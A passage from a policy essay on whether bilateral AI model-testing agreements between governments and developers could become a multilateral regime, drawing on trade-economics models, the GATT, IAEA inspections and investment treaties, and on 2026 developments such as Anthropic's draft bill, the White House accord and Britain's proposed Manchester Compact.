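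No published exercise is known to have used an unreleased model. Anyone could download the models in the first two exercises and in the hacking part of the third. Seah and colleagues don't name the closed model used in the fraud and leak tests, but its developer had already described its language abilities, which suggests it was on the market. The exercises therefore improved the institutes' methods without giving any member earlier access to a model.

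The institutes also divided the work unequally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's documented role in all three exercises and found that those leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise and translated and scored others, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the three. There is no record that Canada, a wealthier country, ran one either, so money can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger part.

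Automatic scoring in the third exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people most able to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring tools. If other governments adopted those tools as a common standard, they would get weaker evidence from tests in the languages their citizens speak.

### Inspect and the 2026 guidance

Common software spreads more easily than access to models. UK AISI has published Inspect, a free program for running and scoring tests, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Singapore has a similar program called Moonshot, and the first exercise used both. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, but its hacking tests used Inspect and code that CAISI had published. Shared software can therefore keep methods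 compatible even when a government doesn't participate. It can't guarantee matching results, because testers still choose the questions, instructions and settings.

The Network turned towards measurement after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the Network had dropped "safety" from its name and that Britain would be its coordinator. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement, including that testers should set their objectives in advance, report uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. CAISI, which had hosted the meeting, was more guarded. NIST called the result a "preliminary consensus" and said that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests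 in the Network.

Detailed guidance followed on 24 July (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) addresses the problem from the reading test. It recommends that testers always score answers by the same rules, but allows them to vary the instructions if they want to find the best a model can do. It also recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgement on a sample of answers.

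The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can score. It doesn't cover tests of agents, attacks on safeguards or studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, which make up much of government institutes' testing before a release. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two governments could both follow it and still disagree about whether a score is alarming.

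Interest in comparable tests extends beyond the Network, which does not include China. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference with many Chinese contributors, called for coordinated evaluations whose evidence others can compare and review. Most of the 24 countries it assessed were relatively weak in technical evaluation and verification.

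### Why governments still run their own tests

No government is publicly known to have accepted another's result in place of its own test of an advanced AI model. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to delay British testing, but did not ask them to replace it with American results.

Secrecy is one obstacle. The Network's guidance suggests keeping test questions private so that they don't end up in models' training data. But a partner who can't see the questions can't repeat the test, which conflicts with the February consensus. The Network hasn't settled what testers should share. Canada's institute addressed this in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian answer, which is that testers should publish a test's purpose and method but withhold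 sensitive material on weapons, cyberattacks and jailbreaks. That would let a partner judge whether the method was sensible, but not whether the testers had carried it out well.

AI institutes could compare how well they test models without revealing their test questions, using a method from ordinary laboratories. An organiser who knows what a sample contains sends it to each laboratory and compares their answers. For AI institutes, the sample could be an open-weight model in which someone had planted 20 hidden flaws. An institute that found 18 would earn more trust than one that found five.

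Different mandates are harder to overcome. UK AISI and its American counterpart acknowledged in the Claude report that their two countries differ on what counts as a harmful request. Canadian testers found an example in the second exercise. One prompt was meant to tempt the model into infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada, so helping was not wrong there. A government could accept a partner's record of what the model wrote, but it would still have to judge the answer under its own law.

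Results that depend on the test set-up cause problems when a government attaches consequences to a score. If a rule applied to any model scoring above 80 on the reading test, the American result would have triggered it, but the British and Singaporean results would not have. Governments could require an institute to report its settings and to test a familiar public model alongside the new one. The institutes brought their mathematics scores close together only by exchanging code and complete logs, and few governments would hand over the logs of a classified weapons test.

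The institutes could therefore most easily recognize each other's results on automated tests with public questions, but those tests are also among the easiest to repeat. Recognition would save far more work on agent and safeguard tests, where the institutes agree least. The Network plans to work on guidance for agents next.

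## Whether those who hold agreements resist a general one

Even if testing institutes solved these technical problems, the governments and developers that already have agreements might prefer to keep them. Trade economists have modelled why members of a preferential deal could turn against wider free trade. The resistance comes from voters in some models and from firms in others.

### How a bilateral deal can use up support for a wider one

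*A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements* (Levy, 1997) models trade deals as decided by majority vote. The outcome then depends on the median voter, who has as many voters on one side of her as on the other. Suppose her standard of living is 100 with no deal, 110 with worldwide free trade and 115 with a bilateral deal. If worldwide free trade comes up first, she votes for it. If the bilateral deal is already in place, she votes against worldwide free trade because it would leave her 5 worse off.

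A voter can gain more from a trade deal with one country than from a deal with all of them, because trade affects her both as a buyer and as a worker. When France and Germany sell each other cars, buyers get more choice and wages hardly change. Adding countries with plentiful cheap labour widens the choice further but may lower her pay. Levy found that deals between countries with similar supplies of labour and capital are the most likely to block a general agreement.

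Levy also concluded that a bilateral deal can never create support for worldwide free trade. If the status quo is worth 100 to the median voter and worldwide free trade is worth 95, she rejects worldwide free trade at the start. She will accept a bilateral deal only if it leaves her with at least 100, so she will still reject worldwide free trade afterwards. This contradicts the optimists' momentum argument, but it assumes that the bilateral deal doesn't change what worldwide free trade is worth to her. If the deal moved her from a shrinking textile mill to an exporting firm, worldwide free trade might be worth 105 to her.

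In *Regionalism and Multilateralism* (Krishna 1998), the resistance to a general agreement comes from firms, and governments care about their own firms' profits. Suppose Canada, Mexico and Chile each have one firm making the same machine at no cost, and each country charges a tariff of 2 per imported machine. In each country, the price is 12 minus the number of machines sold there, and each firm sells whatever amount is most profitable given its rivals' sales. With no deal, the local firm sells four machines and each foreign firm sells two, so the price is 4. The local firm earns 4 × 4 = 16, and each foreign firm earns 2 × 2 = 4 after paying the tariff. The table gives the profits in each case.

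| | No deal | Canada and Mexico sign | Free trade among all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian firm in Canada | 16 | 12.25 | 9 |
| Canadian firm in Mexico | 4 | 12.25 | 9 |
| Canadian firm in Chile | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Canadian firm, total | 24 | 28.5 | 27 |
| Chilean firm, total | 24 | 20.5 | 27 |

All three firms would earn more under free trade than with no deal, so all three governments would agree to it at the start. Once Canada and Mexico have signed a bilateral deal, free trade would cost their firms 1.5 each, and both governments refuse it. Chile's firm wants to join but can't. Canadian buyers would also gain from free trade, because it would cut the price from 3.5 to 3, but they have no influence in this model.

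The Canadian and Mexican firms profit partly at the Chilean firm's expense. Krishna explained in lecture slides that without this diversion of trade, swapping market access is politically close to a zero-sum game, because one partner's firm gains abroad what the other partner's firm loses at home. Diversion lets both firms gain, so the agreements that governments find easiest to sign are also the most likely to stop them from reaching a general one.

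### When bilateral deals help

*Bilateralism, multilateralism, and the quest for global free trade* (Saggi and Yildiz, 2010) finds the opposite result. It compares two sets of rules for three countries. Under the first, any two countries may sign a free trade agreement. Under the second, two countries may lower tariffs together only if they give the third country the same cuts. When the countries are alike, both sets lead to global free trade. When they differ in how much they produce, global free trade is in some cases stable only if bilateral deals are allowed.

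A country has less reason to stay out of global free trade when others can sign a deal that excludes it. Suppose global free trade is worth 7 to Chile. If Canada and Mexico must extend their tariff cuts to everyone, Chile can refuse to open its own market and still enjoy the lower tariffs, which might be worth 8, so it stays out. If Canada and Mexico can sign a deal that excludes Chile, staying out might be worth only 5, so Chile joins.

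A country excluded from a free trade agreement may face lower tariffs than it did before. In the worked version of Saggi and Yildiz's 2009 model, three identical countries each charge a tariff of 11 when there is no deal. If two of them sign a free trade agreement, they charge the third only 4. The third country is then better off than with no deal, but still worse off than under equal treatment, because its rival pays no tariff.

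These models are less contradictory than they look. In all of them, Chile wants to join or can be induced to. In Krishna's model, Canada and Mexico lose by letting Chile in, whereas in Saggi and Yildiz's, when free trade is stable, no two countries can do better by breaking away as a pair. The practical question is whether the insiders have something to lose from a general agreement.

### What happened to tariffs

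In *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, the economist Nuno Limão compared, product by product, the tariff cuts that the United States agreed to in the GATT talks that ended in 1994. He found smaller cuts on goods that the country imported under preferences. Limão (2006), in *Preferential vs. Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, reviewed this result and a similar one for Europe. The European result comes from Karacaovali and Limão (2008), who studied the tariffs that the EU negotiated in two worldwide rounds and found that several of its preferential deals had hindered its general tariff cuts. They found no such effect when countries joined the EU itself.

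Another study of American imports, *Preferential trade agreements*, found the effect only for goods that received a full preference. This suggests that the United States was protecting the value of a complete exemption, which a general cut would have reduced.

A rich country may care about the value of the trade preferences it grants because it gets something in return. *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block* models deals in which a country offers lower tariffs in exchange for cooperation on matters such as labour standards or patents. If the country lowers its tariffs for everyone, it has less to withhold and can extract less cooperation, which gives it a reason to resist general tariff cuts.

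In Latin America, by contrast, countries that gave their partners a tariff preference in an industry later lowered their tariffs on outsiders in the same industry. Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008) found this in *Does regionalism affect trade liberalization towards non-members?*, which followed tariffs in ten countries, industry by industry, from 1990 to 2001. The cuts were larger when the partners were important suppliers. The researchers found no such effect in customs unions, perhaps because no member can lower a shared outside tariff alone. Even so, they reported in a VoxEU column that neither customs unions nor free trade areas had made their members more protectionist towards outsiders.

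Both sets of findings could be right. Limão measured the tariffs that large economies promised in worldwide negotiations, while Estevadeordal and colleagues measured the tariffs that smaller economies actually charged, which a government can lower on its own. Tariffs can also fall even when an agreement is a stumbling block in Limão's sense. If the United States cut a tariff by 3 percentage points when it would otherwise have cut it by 5, outsiders still gained.

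The two groups of countries probably also had different motives. A government with high tariffs can lose a lot from trade diversion, and it can repair the damage by lowering its tariffs on outsiders. The United States already had low tariffs, so it had less damage to repair, and it had more use for preferences as a bargaining tool. I therefore expect an insider to resist a general agreement when exclusivity gives it leverage, and to accept one when exclusivity causes it large losses.

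### Who would lose from a general testing rule

A general rule could require every advanced model to be tested before release and give every participating government timely access or at least a summary of the results. Those who now hold agreements would have different things to lose under such a rule.

| | What separate agreements give it | What it could lose under a general rule |
|---|---|---|
| The US government | An early look at new models and a say in who else gets them | Its head start and its bargaining power |
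| Britain | Early access that most allies lack | Special standing and possibly some testing time |
| Developers | A choice of government testers and flexible terms | The freedom to refuse, and some control over launch dates |

The US government's position is like that of the country with non-trade objectives. If British and Japanese testers had guaranteed access, American officials could no longer ask for anything in return for allowing it. The September 2026 request to make UK AISI wait is consistent with an interest in keeping that bargaining power. The October reversal is less consistent with it, though excluding a tester that finds flaws the Americans missed would hurt the United States too.

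The administration has also shown little support for binding rules at home. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation and that legislation had largely stalled. This is poor evidence for the stumbling-block theory, because an administration that dislikes regulation would probably behave the same way without any testing agreements.

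Britain has acted less like Krishna's firms, although it lobbied for an exemption of its own in June. UK AISI gives away its testing software, publishes findings on named models and coordinates the International Network, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact on human control of AI. These steps require fairly little sacrifice. Giving up testing days so that a Canadian institute could have them would require more, and Britain has not publicly offered to do so.

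### What developers have asked for

Several developers have asked for a law, although they would seem to have the most obvious reason to resist one, since it would replace their light, non-binding terms.

Before 2026 Anthropic mostly backed transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June its chief executive, Amodei, went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It compared advanced models to aircraft and proposed compulsory testing by a qualified third party for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could run them. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable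 risks, with protections against political favouritism.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for American legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on using AI to build better AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that one speed limit would be to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next.

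Other developers made their own appeals within hours. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Burnham's pact. The companies agreed that something should be done, but Amodei's plan was received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

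These appeals are evidence against the simple stumbling-block argument that insiders defend their existing terms. But a rule can be general in two ways, by covering every developer or by serving every government. Amodei's legislation would cover every developer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would face the same tests as Anthropic, so being careful would no longer put a company at a competitive disadvantage. The legislation would not help British or Kenyan testers unless Congress added a provision on sharing. Burnham's pact does extend across borders, but the principle that humans must always control AI does not specify who may examine a model.

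### The leaked draft bill

A confidential draft bill is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than its essays are. Politico obtained the draft in October, after the company had been showing it to lawmakers. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented policies Anthropic had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

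The bill was narrower than the June essay in some important ways. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The developer could pay its own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. In June Amodei had wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators. The department would also have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators.

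Hashim finds Anthropic's draft much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, though better on company security and containment failures. The comparison is unflattering because a safety group had already complained that an early version of that bill did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

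Both bills would override some state AI laws. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim feared that passing it would prevent stronger regulation later. This resembles Levy's argument, but with a weak federal law in place of the bilateral deal. Legislators who might have voted for a strict law could decide that the weak one was good enough.

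The same could be true of the voluntary testing agreements, but there is little sign of it so far. Australia planned compulsory third-party evaluation despite its memorandum with Anthropic. In the United States, calls for legislation grew louder in the months after CAISI added three developers to its testing agreements.

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its head of federal affairs called the language on state laws "not precise enough". By the end of November, Amodei was asking for embedded evaluators and government power to block training as well as release. The backlash may have changed Anthropic's position, or the company may always have planned to ask for more later.

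### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a big laboratory can absorb, especially if it sells a single family of models, but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

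A fixed compliance cost weighs more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it, while one with $40 million spends half. The firms Krishna describes gain by keeping a rival out of a preferential deal, but a developer could get the same benefit from a general rule that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A developer's support for a general rule therefore doesn't show that it is acting in the public interest.

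Amodei's June proposal partly addresses this, because its computing threshold would exempt most small models. The threshold would still hurt a start-up that hopes to grow past it. It would also leave a gap in safety. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

Critics on the right and the left are suspicious of the companies. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs to keep its place in what is effectively an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

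The leaked draft doesn't fit Sacks's version of the charge well. A company trying to price out its rivals would want expensive audits by licensed evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would have produced cheap ones. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The draft looks more like the work of a company afraid of its own government, and both Hashim and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz read it that way. That fear was reasonable after the June export controls, and it gives Anthropic a motive to limit official discretion that is unrelated to any wish to keep testing bilateral.

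### Cheap words and costly acts

A company risks little by endorsing a law that is unlikely to pass. If a law would cost a developer $100 million and has a 5 per cent chance of passing, supporting it has an expected cost of at most $5 million, and the favourable publicity may be worth more. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's September warnings as running into political intransigence in Washington. The companies' statements that autumn therefore had a low expected cost, whether or not they were sincere.

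*David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks made a related point in September, when he asked why developers need the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei answers that only a law can make everyone comply.

Actions that require a company to give something up are more informative. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Both steps suggest that the company accepts more scrutiny and delay than its agreements require. But it can reverse either of them, and neither gives a foreign government any access. Anthropic worked against a wider testing system when it released Mythos 5.1 without British tests. If the White House had already asked it to hold the model back, however, we can infer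 little about the company's preferences from that decision.

Better evidence should arrive in 2027. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton reports that their leaders have joined the calls for a bill, although the White House may resist it. As a law becomes more likely, supporting one will have greater consequences for companies, and they will have to take positions on particular clauses. Their response to a clause requiring American testers to share summaries with other governments would be the best evidence of their attitude to a global regime. Such a clause would add almost nothing to a developer's costs, so a developer that opposed it could not easily cite expense as the reason.

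## How earlier bilateral systems became multilateral, or did not

Governments have sometimes replaced bilateral deals with a common system. American trade agreements of the 1930s led to the GATT, and in the 1960s international inspectors began to take over nuclear checks that the United States had arranged country by country. Two other large networks of bilateral treaties, the European trade treaties that began in 1860 and the investment treaties that began in 1959, never became multilateral agreements.

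### The Cobden-Chevalier treaty

Richard Cobden of Britain and Michel Chevalier of France negotiated a trade treaty in secret in late 1859, and their governments signed it in January 1860. France lowered its duties on goods such as steam engines and leather, and Britain lowered its duties on wine and French fashion goods. Each also promised the other most-favored-nation (MFN) treatment.

Other governments then sought similar treaties, as Baldwin's domino theory would predict. Lampe (2010), in *Explaining Nineteenth-Century Bilateralism*, counts 56 of them in Europe within 15 years. His statistical tests, on 13 European countries and the United States, suggest that fear of losing trade to countries that already had treaties helps to explain who signed, along with domestic politics and the ordinary gains from trade. The most-favored-nation clauses extended each new tariff cut to earlier signatories,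 so something close to a common trading system emerged without a general treaty.

The same clauses also weakened the system. After 1865, governments increasingly signed treaties that promised MFN treatment but cut no tariffs, which let them free-ride on other countries' cuts. The network had no institution that could call all the governments back to negotiate. Some historians date the end of the liberal period to 1879, when protection began to return on the Continent, and others to 1914.

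Historians also disagree about whether the treaties increased trade much. Accominotti and Flandreau (2006), in *Does Bilateralism Promote Trade?*, found that trade grew quickly in the 1850s and slowed after 1860, most noticeably in Europe. Customs revenue as a share of imports, a rough measure of protection, was already falling before the 1860 treaty. They concluded that countries had mostly opened their markets on their own and that the treaties added nothing. Timini (2023), in *Revisiting the 'Cobden-Chevalier network' trade and welfare effects*, used data from 1855 to 1875 and found large gains in trade among members, though these varied by treaty.

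Total trade can slow even while treaty partners trade more with each other than they would have without the treaties. Timini's method also accounts for domestic sales, so it can detect buyers switching from domestic to foreign suppliers. His results are probably the better evidence of what the treaties did, but the effects he found varied, so the number of treaties, 56, is a poor measure of their effect. Counting AI memoranda has the same weakness, since some provide for early access to models and others only for technical exchange.

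### From American bilateral deals to the GATT

In 1934 the US Congress authorised the president to cut tariffs by up to half in agreements with other countries, without a separate vote on each. By 1945 the United States had signed such agreements with more than two dozen countries. Nearly all of them contained an unconditional MFN clause, and their wording became fairly standard. The GATT's drafters borrowed heavily from them. For example, a 1942 agreement with Mexico let either country suspend a tariff cut that seriously injured its producers, and a similar clause became Article XIX of the GATT.

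In 1947, delegations from 23 countries met in Geneva and held more than a hundred negotiations at about the same time, still in pairs and product by product. They then combined the results in one agreement, whose MFN rule gave every member the benefit of each bargain. This removed some of the uncertainty of the 1860s, because a government could see what all the others were offering before it committed.

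The bilateral programme also gave American officials the legal authority to join the GATT. They used the 1934 law, which Congress had renewed in 1945, and didn't need a new treaty vote. This is a fairly direct case of bilateral deals helping to create a multilateral system. But the United States was by far the largest economy after the war, its government wanted open markets, and it accepted that war-damaged countries would open theirs more slowly. It's hard to know whether the earlier agreements would have led to a multilateral system without that support.

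The GATT was meant as a stopgap until governments could set up a much stronger institution, the International Trade Organization. The US Congress never approved that organization, and the Truman administration gave up on it in 1950. The GATT continued with a small secretariat until the WTO replaced it in 1995. A multilateral system can evidently start with a weak institution if its most powerful member wants the system to work.

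### How the IAEA took over American inspections

In nuclear technology, the United States first sought a multilateral agreement. Its Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international organisation. One explanation for the plan's failure, cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, is that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

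From 1955 the United States made bilateral agreements to supply friendly countries with research reactors and fuel. In return, the countries promised to use these peacefully and to admit American inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, with a statute that let it take over such inspections if both parties asked. In 1963 Japan, the United States and the IAEA signed the first agreement to transfer inspections to the agency, and other countries followed.

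The United States had practical reasons to hand inspections over to the IAEA. It no longer had to send its own inspectors to dozens of countries, and a common inspector made it harder for buyers to find a supplier with laxer checks. It also gave up little control, because the transfer agreements suspended American inspection rights instead of cancelling them, so American inspectors could return if the IAEA stopped inspecting.

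The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then made IAEA inspections compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. According to one work that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The bilateral agreements had given the IAEA something to inspect and several years of practice by the time this shared interest appeared, but they had not created the interest.

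In the 1950s the United States inspected the countries it supplied with nuclear technology, and could refuse to sell to any that didn't agree. With AI today, it is the customers who want to inspect the supplier. By 1963 the United States was handing over its right to check other countries' reactors. A general AI testing system would require a much larger concession, because the United States would have to accept foreign checks on its own companies.

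AI testing also differs technically from nuclear inspection, because a nuclear inspector can compare the uranium in a store with the amount in the records, while AI testers have no such inventory of dangerous abilities. Another study in Hatz's review, on American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, found that the more complex the technology, the more trust the two sides needed, because each risked exposing sensitive information. Testing a frontier model seems complex enough to require a high degree of trust.

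### Investment treaties and Schill's argument

A bilateral investment treaty protects each country's companies when they invest in the other, for example against seizure of a factory without compensation. Most such treaties let a company bring a claim against the host government before a panel of arbitrators. According to Brown's *The Multilateralization of International Investment Law*, Germany and Pakistan signed the first in 1959, and there were 2,833 by the end of 2011. Rich countries tried to replace these treaties with a single Multilateral Agreement on Investment, but the talks collapsed in 1998.

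The legal scholar Stephan Schill argues in *Investment Treaties* (2008) that bilateral investment treaties increasingly work like a multilateral system anyway. His first reason is that they are so similar. Britain, Germany, the United States and others negotiate from model texts, many of which go back to a 1967 draft convention that never became binding but helped to standardise the bilateral treaties.

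Most-favoured-nation (MFN) clauses connect these treaties by making it difficult for a government to reserve better terms for one partner. In *Maffezini v. Spain*, an Argentine investor's treaty required him to wait before starting arbitration. The arbitrators allowed him to rely on the better terms in Spain's treaties with other countries, which let investors start sooner.

Companies can also choose their treaty by setting up a subsidiary in a country that has a favorable one. In *Tokios Tokelés v. Ukraine*, arbitrators let Ukrainian owners use a company registered abroad to bring a claim against Ukraine. Finally, arbitrators pay close attention to earlier decisions, including those under other treaties, so their interpretations tend to converge.

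Rulings under bilateral investment treaties do not always converge. When the Czech Republic took measures against a media company, the company's direct shareholder and the man who controlled that shareholder brought separate claims under different treaties. One panel ordered the government to pay about $270 million, while the other found only a minor breach and awarded nothing. There was no appeals court to reconcile the rulings. Schill replies that such conflicts are relatively rare, which may be true.

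In *The New Debate on the Interpretation of MFN Clauses in Investment Treaties*, Batifort and Heath object to the central part of his argument. They want arbitrators to interpret each MFN clause by its own wording instead of presuming that it brings in better terms from other treaties. The arbitrators in *İçkale v. Turkmenistan* took a similarly narrow view in 2016. Some governments have also begun to write narrower clauses. Under the EU's trade agreement with Canada, for example, promises in another treaty do not by themselves count as better treatment.

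Schill (2017), in *MFN Clauses as Bilateral Commitments to Multilateralism*, concedes that investors will usually fail if they try to use these newer clauses to claim another treaty's protections, but maintains that the clauses don't change what governments promised in older treaties. He seems to have the stronger argument about the older treaties, because arbitrators had been accepting this use of MFN clauses since the first known case in 1990. But the newer drafting shows that a system connected by such clauses is fragile, because governments can disconnect later treaties from it by changing a few sentences.

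Schill's mechanisms also depend on investors who can read the treaties and arbitrators who can enforce them. A government that wanted equal treatment from an AI developer would usually have no way to read the developer's other agreements and nowhere to bring a claim. The closest equivalent to choosing a better treaty is for a government without access to get information from a partner that has access, as Australia might through its agreement with Britain.

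### What the successful cases had in common

| | Equal-treatment clause | Similar texts | Willing leading power | Common body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade treaties from 1860 | Yes | Yes | Britain and France, at first | None | A wide network, but no general treaty |
| American trade deals from 1934 | Yes | Yes | The United States | A small secretariat after 1947 | The GATT |
| Nuclear inspections from 1955 | No | Yes | The United States | The IAEA | Common inspections |
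| Investment treaties from 1959 | Yes | Yes | None able to secure a general treaty | Separate arbitration panels | Partly common rules |
| AI testing in 2026 | None published | In part | Britain, but not the United States | A network that works on methods | Undecided |

Similar texts appear in all four histories, so they can't explain why only two ended in a general agreement. Equal-treatment clauses can't explain it either, since the nuclear agreements succeeded without one. Both successes had a leading power that wanted a common system, and both had a body, however small, to run it. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and a willing leading power may create whatever else it needs. But if the pattern holds, AI testing lacks the conditions that mattered most.

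The texts of the bilateral AI testing agreements are the most promising part of the system. Anthropic's memoranda with Asia-Pacific governments have much in common, and a company that signs most of the agreements could offer every partner the same wording, as a government does with a model treaty. But copying the memoranda signed so far would spread technical exchange, not access to models before release.

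The United States controls access to most of the leading models, and its government opposes new institutions. *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Washington would press members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies. Britain is willing to lead, but it cannot open American companies' models to other countries the way the United States could once open its own market. The International Network has no mandate to take over its members' testing.

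### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

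The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

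This text is common to several developers, unlike the separate testing agreements. It also covers Meta and Nvidia, which have no published agreement with CAISI, but leaves out Microsoft, which has one. None of the dated commitments gives any government access to a model. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own procedures may never test whether the company's model can help with a cyberattack, and the published commitments don't require the company to show the audit to anyone abroad.

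The accord could still help other governments if the auditors worked to a shared standard and published their conclusions. A British or Japanese official could then see which company had fallen short and how. When each company sets its own minimum standards, two clean audits might mean different things.

### The Manchester Compact and the Miami summit

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a general agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that he hoped to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out four principles for it. People should keep control of AI and be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose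 risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The third principle comes closest to a testing rule, but it doesn't specify whether the experts would work for governments, whether they would see a model before release, or who would receive their findings. Either an accountant reviewing a company's paperwork or a UK AISI team attacking a model with its safeguards off could satisfy it.

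Any compact would first have to get through the G20, whose members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. The group works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact, and it has no permanent staff who could run tests afterwards. Kenya would be represented only through the African Union. The summit meant to agree the compact takes place in Manchester in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). That is a long time to wait if models keep improving at their recent pace.

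The American G20 presidency comes first. G20 members agreed on principles for emerging technologies at a September meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, but IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) described their aim as faster innovation, investment and growth. Leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). Burnham's office had promised that UK AISI would publish details of new international standards before the summit, for discussion, but there was no sign of them by 6 December. Given Washington's position on new oversight bodies, the summit seems unlikely to produce a testing agreement, though it could show which governments are interested in one.

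Britain can act on another part of Burnham's plan without anyone's vote. He is "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of UK AISI to other countries, and his office named no conditions for accepting the offer. The latest budget set aside £500 million, but this must pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing.

Britain would be sharing its testing expertise, while the companies would still control access to their unreleased models. UK AISI could help Kenyan officials test a released model in Swahili without anyone's permission. It could perhaps also include their questions in its own tests of an unreleased model, but the developer would have to agree before Kenya could see the answers, and the US government might object.

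### The United Nations

The UN is the most open current route. The General Assembly, in which all 193 members have a vote, decided in 2025 to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses existing research, and the dialogue is a forum for governments and others to discuss policy. Neither tests models or gives anyone the right to access them.

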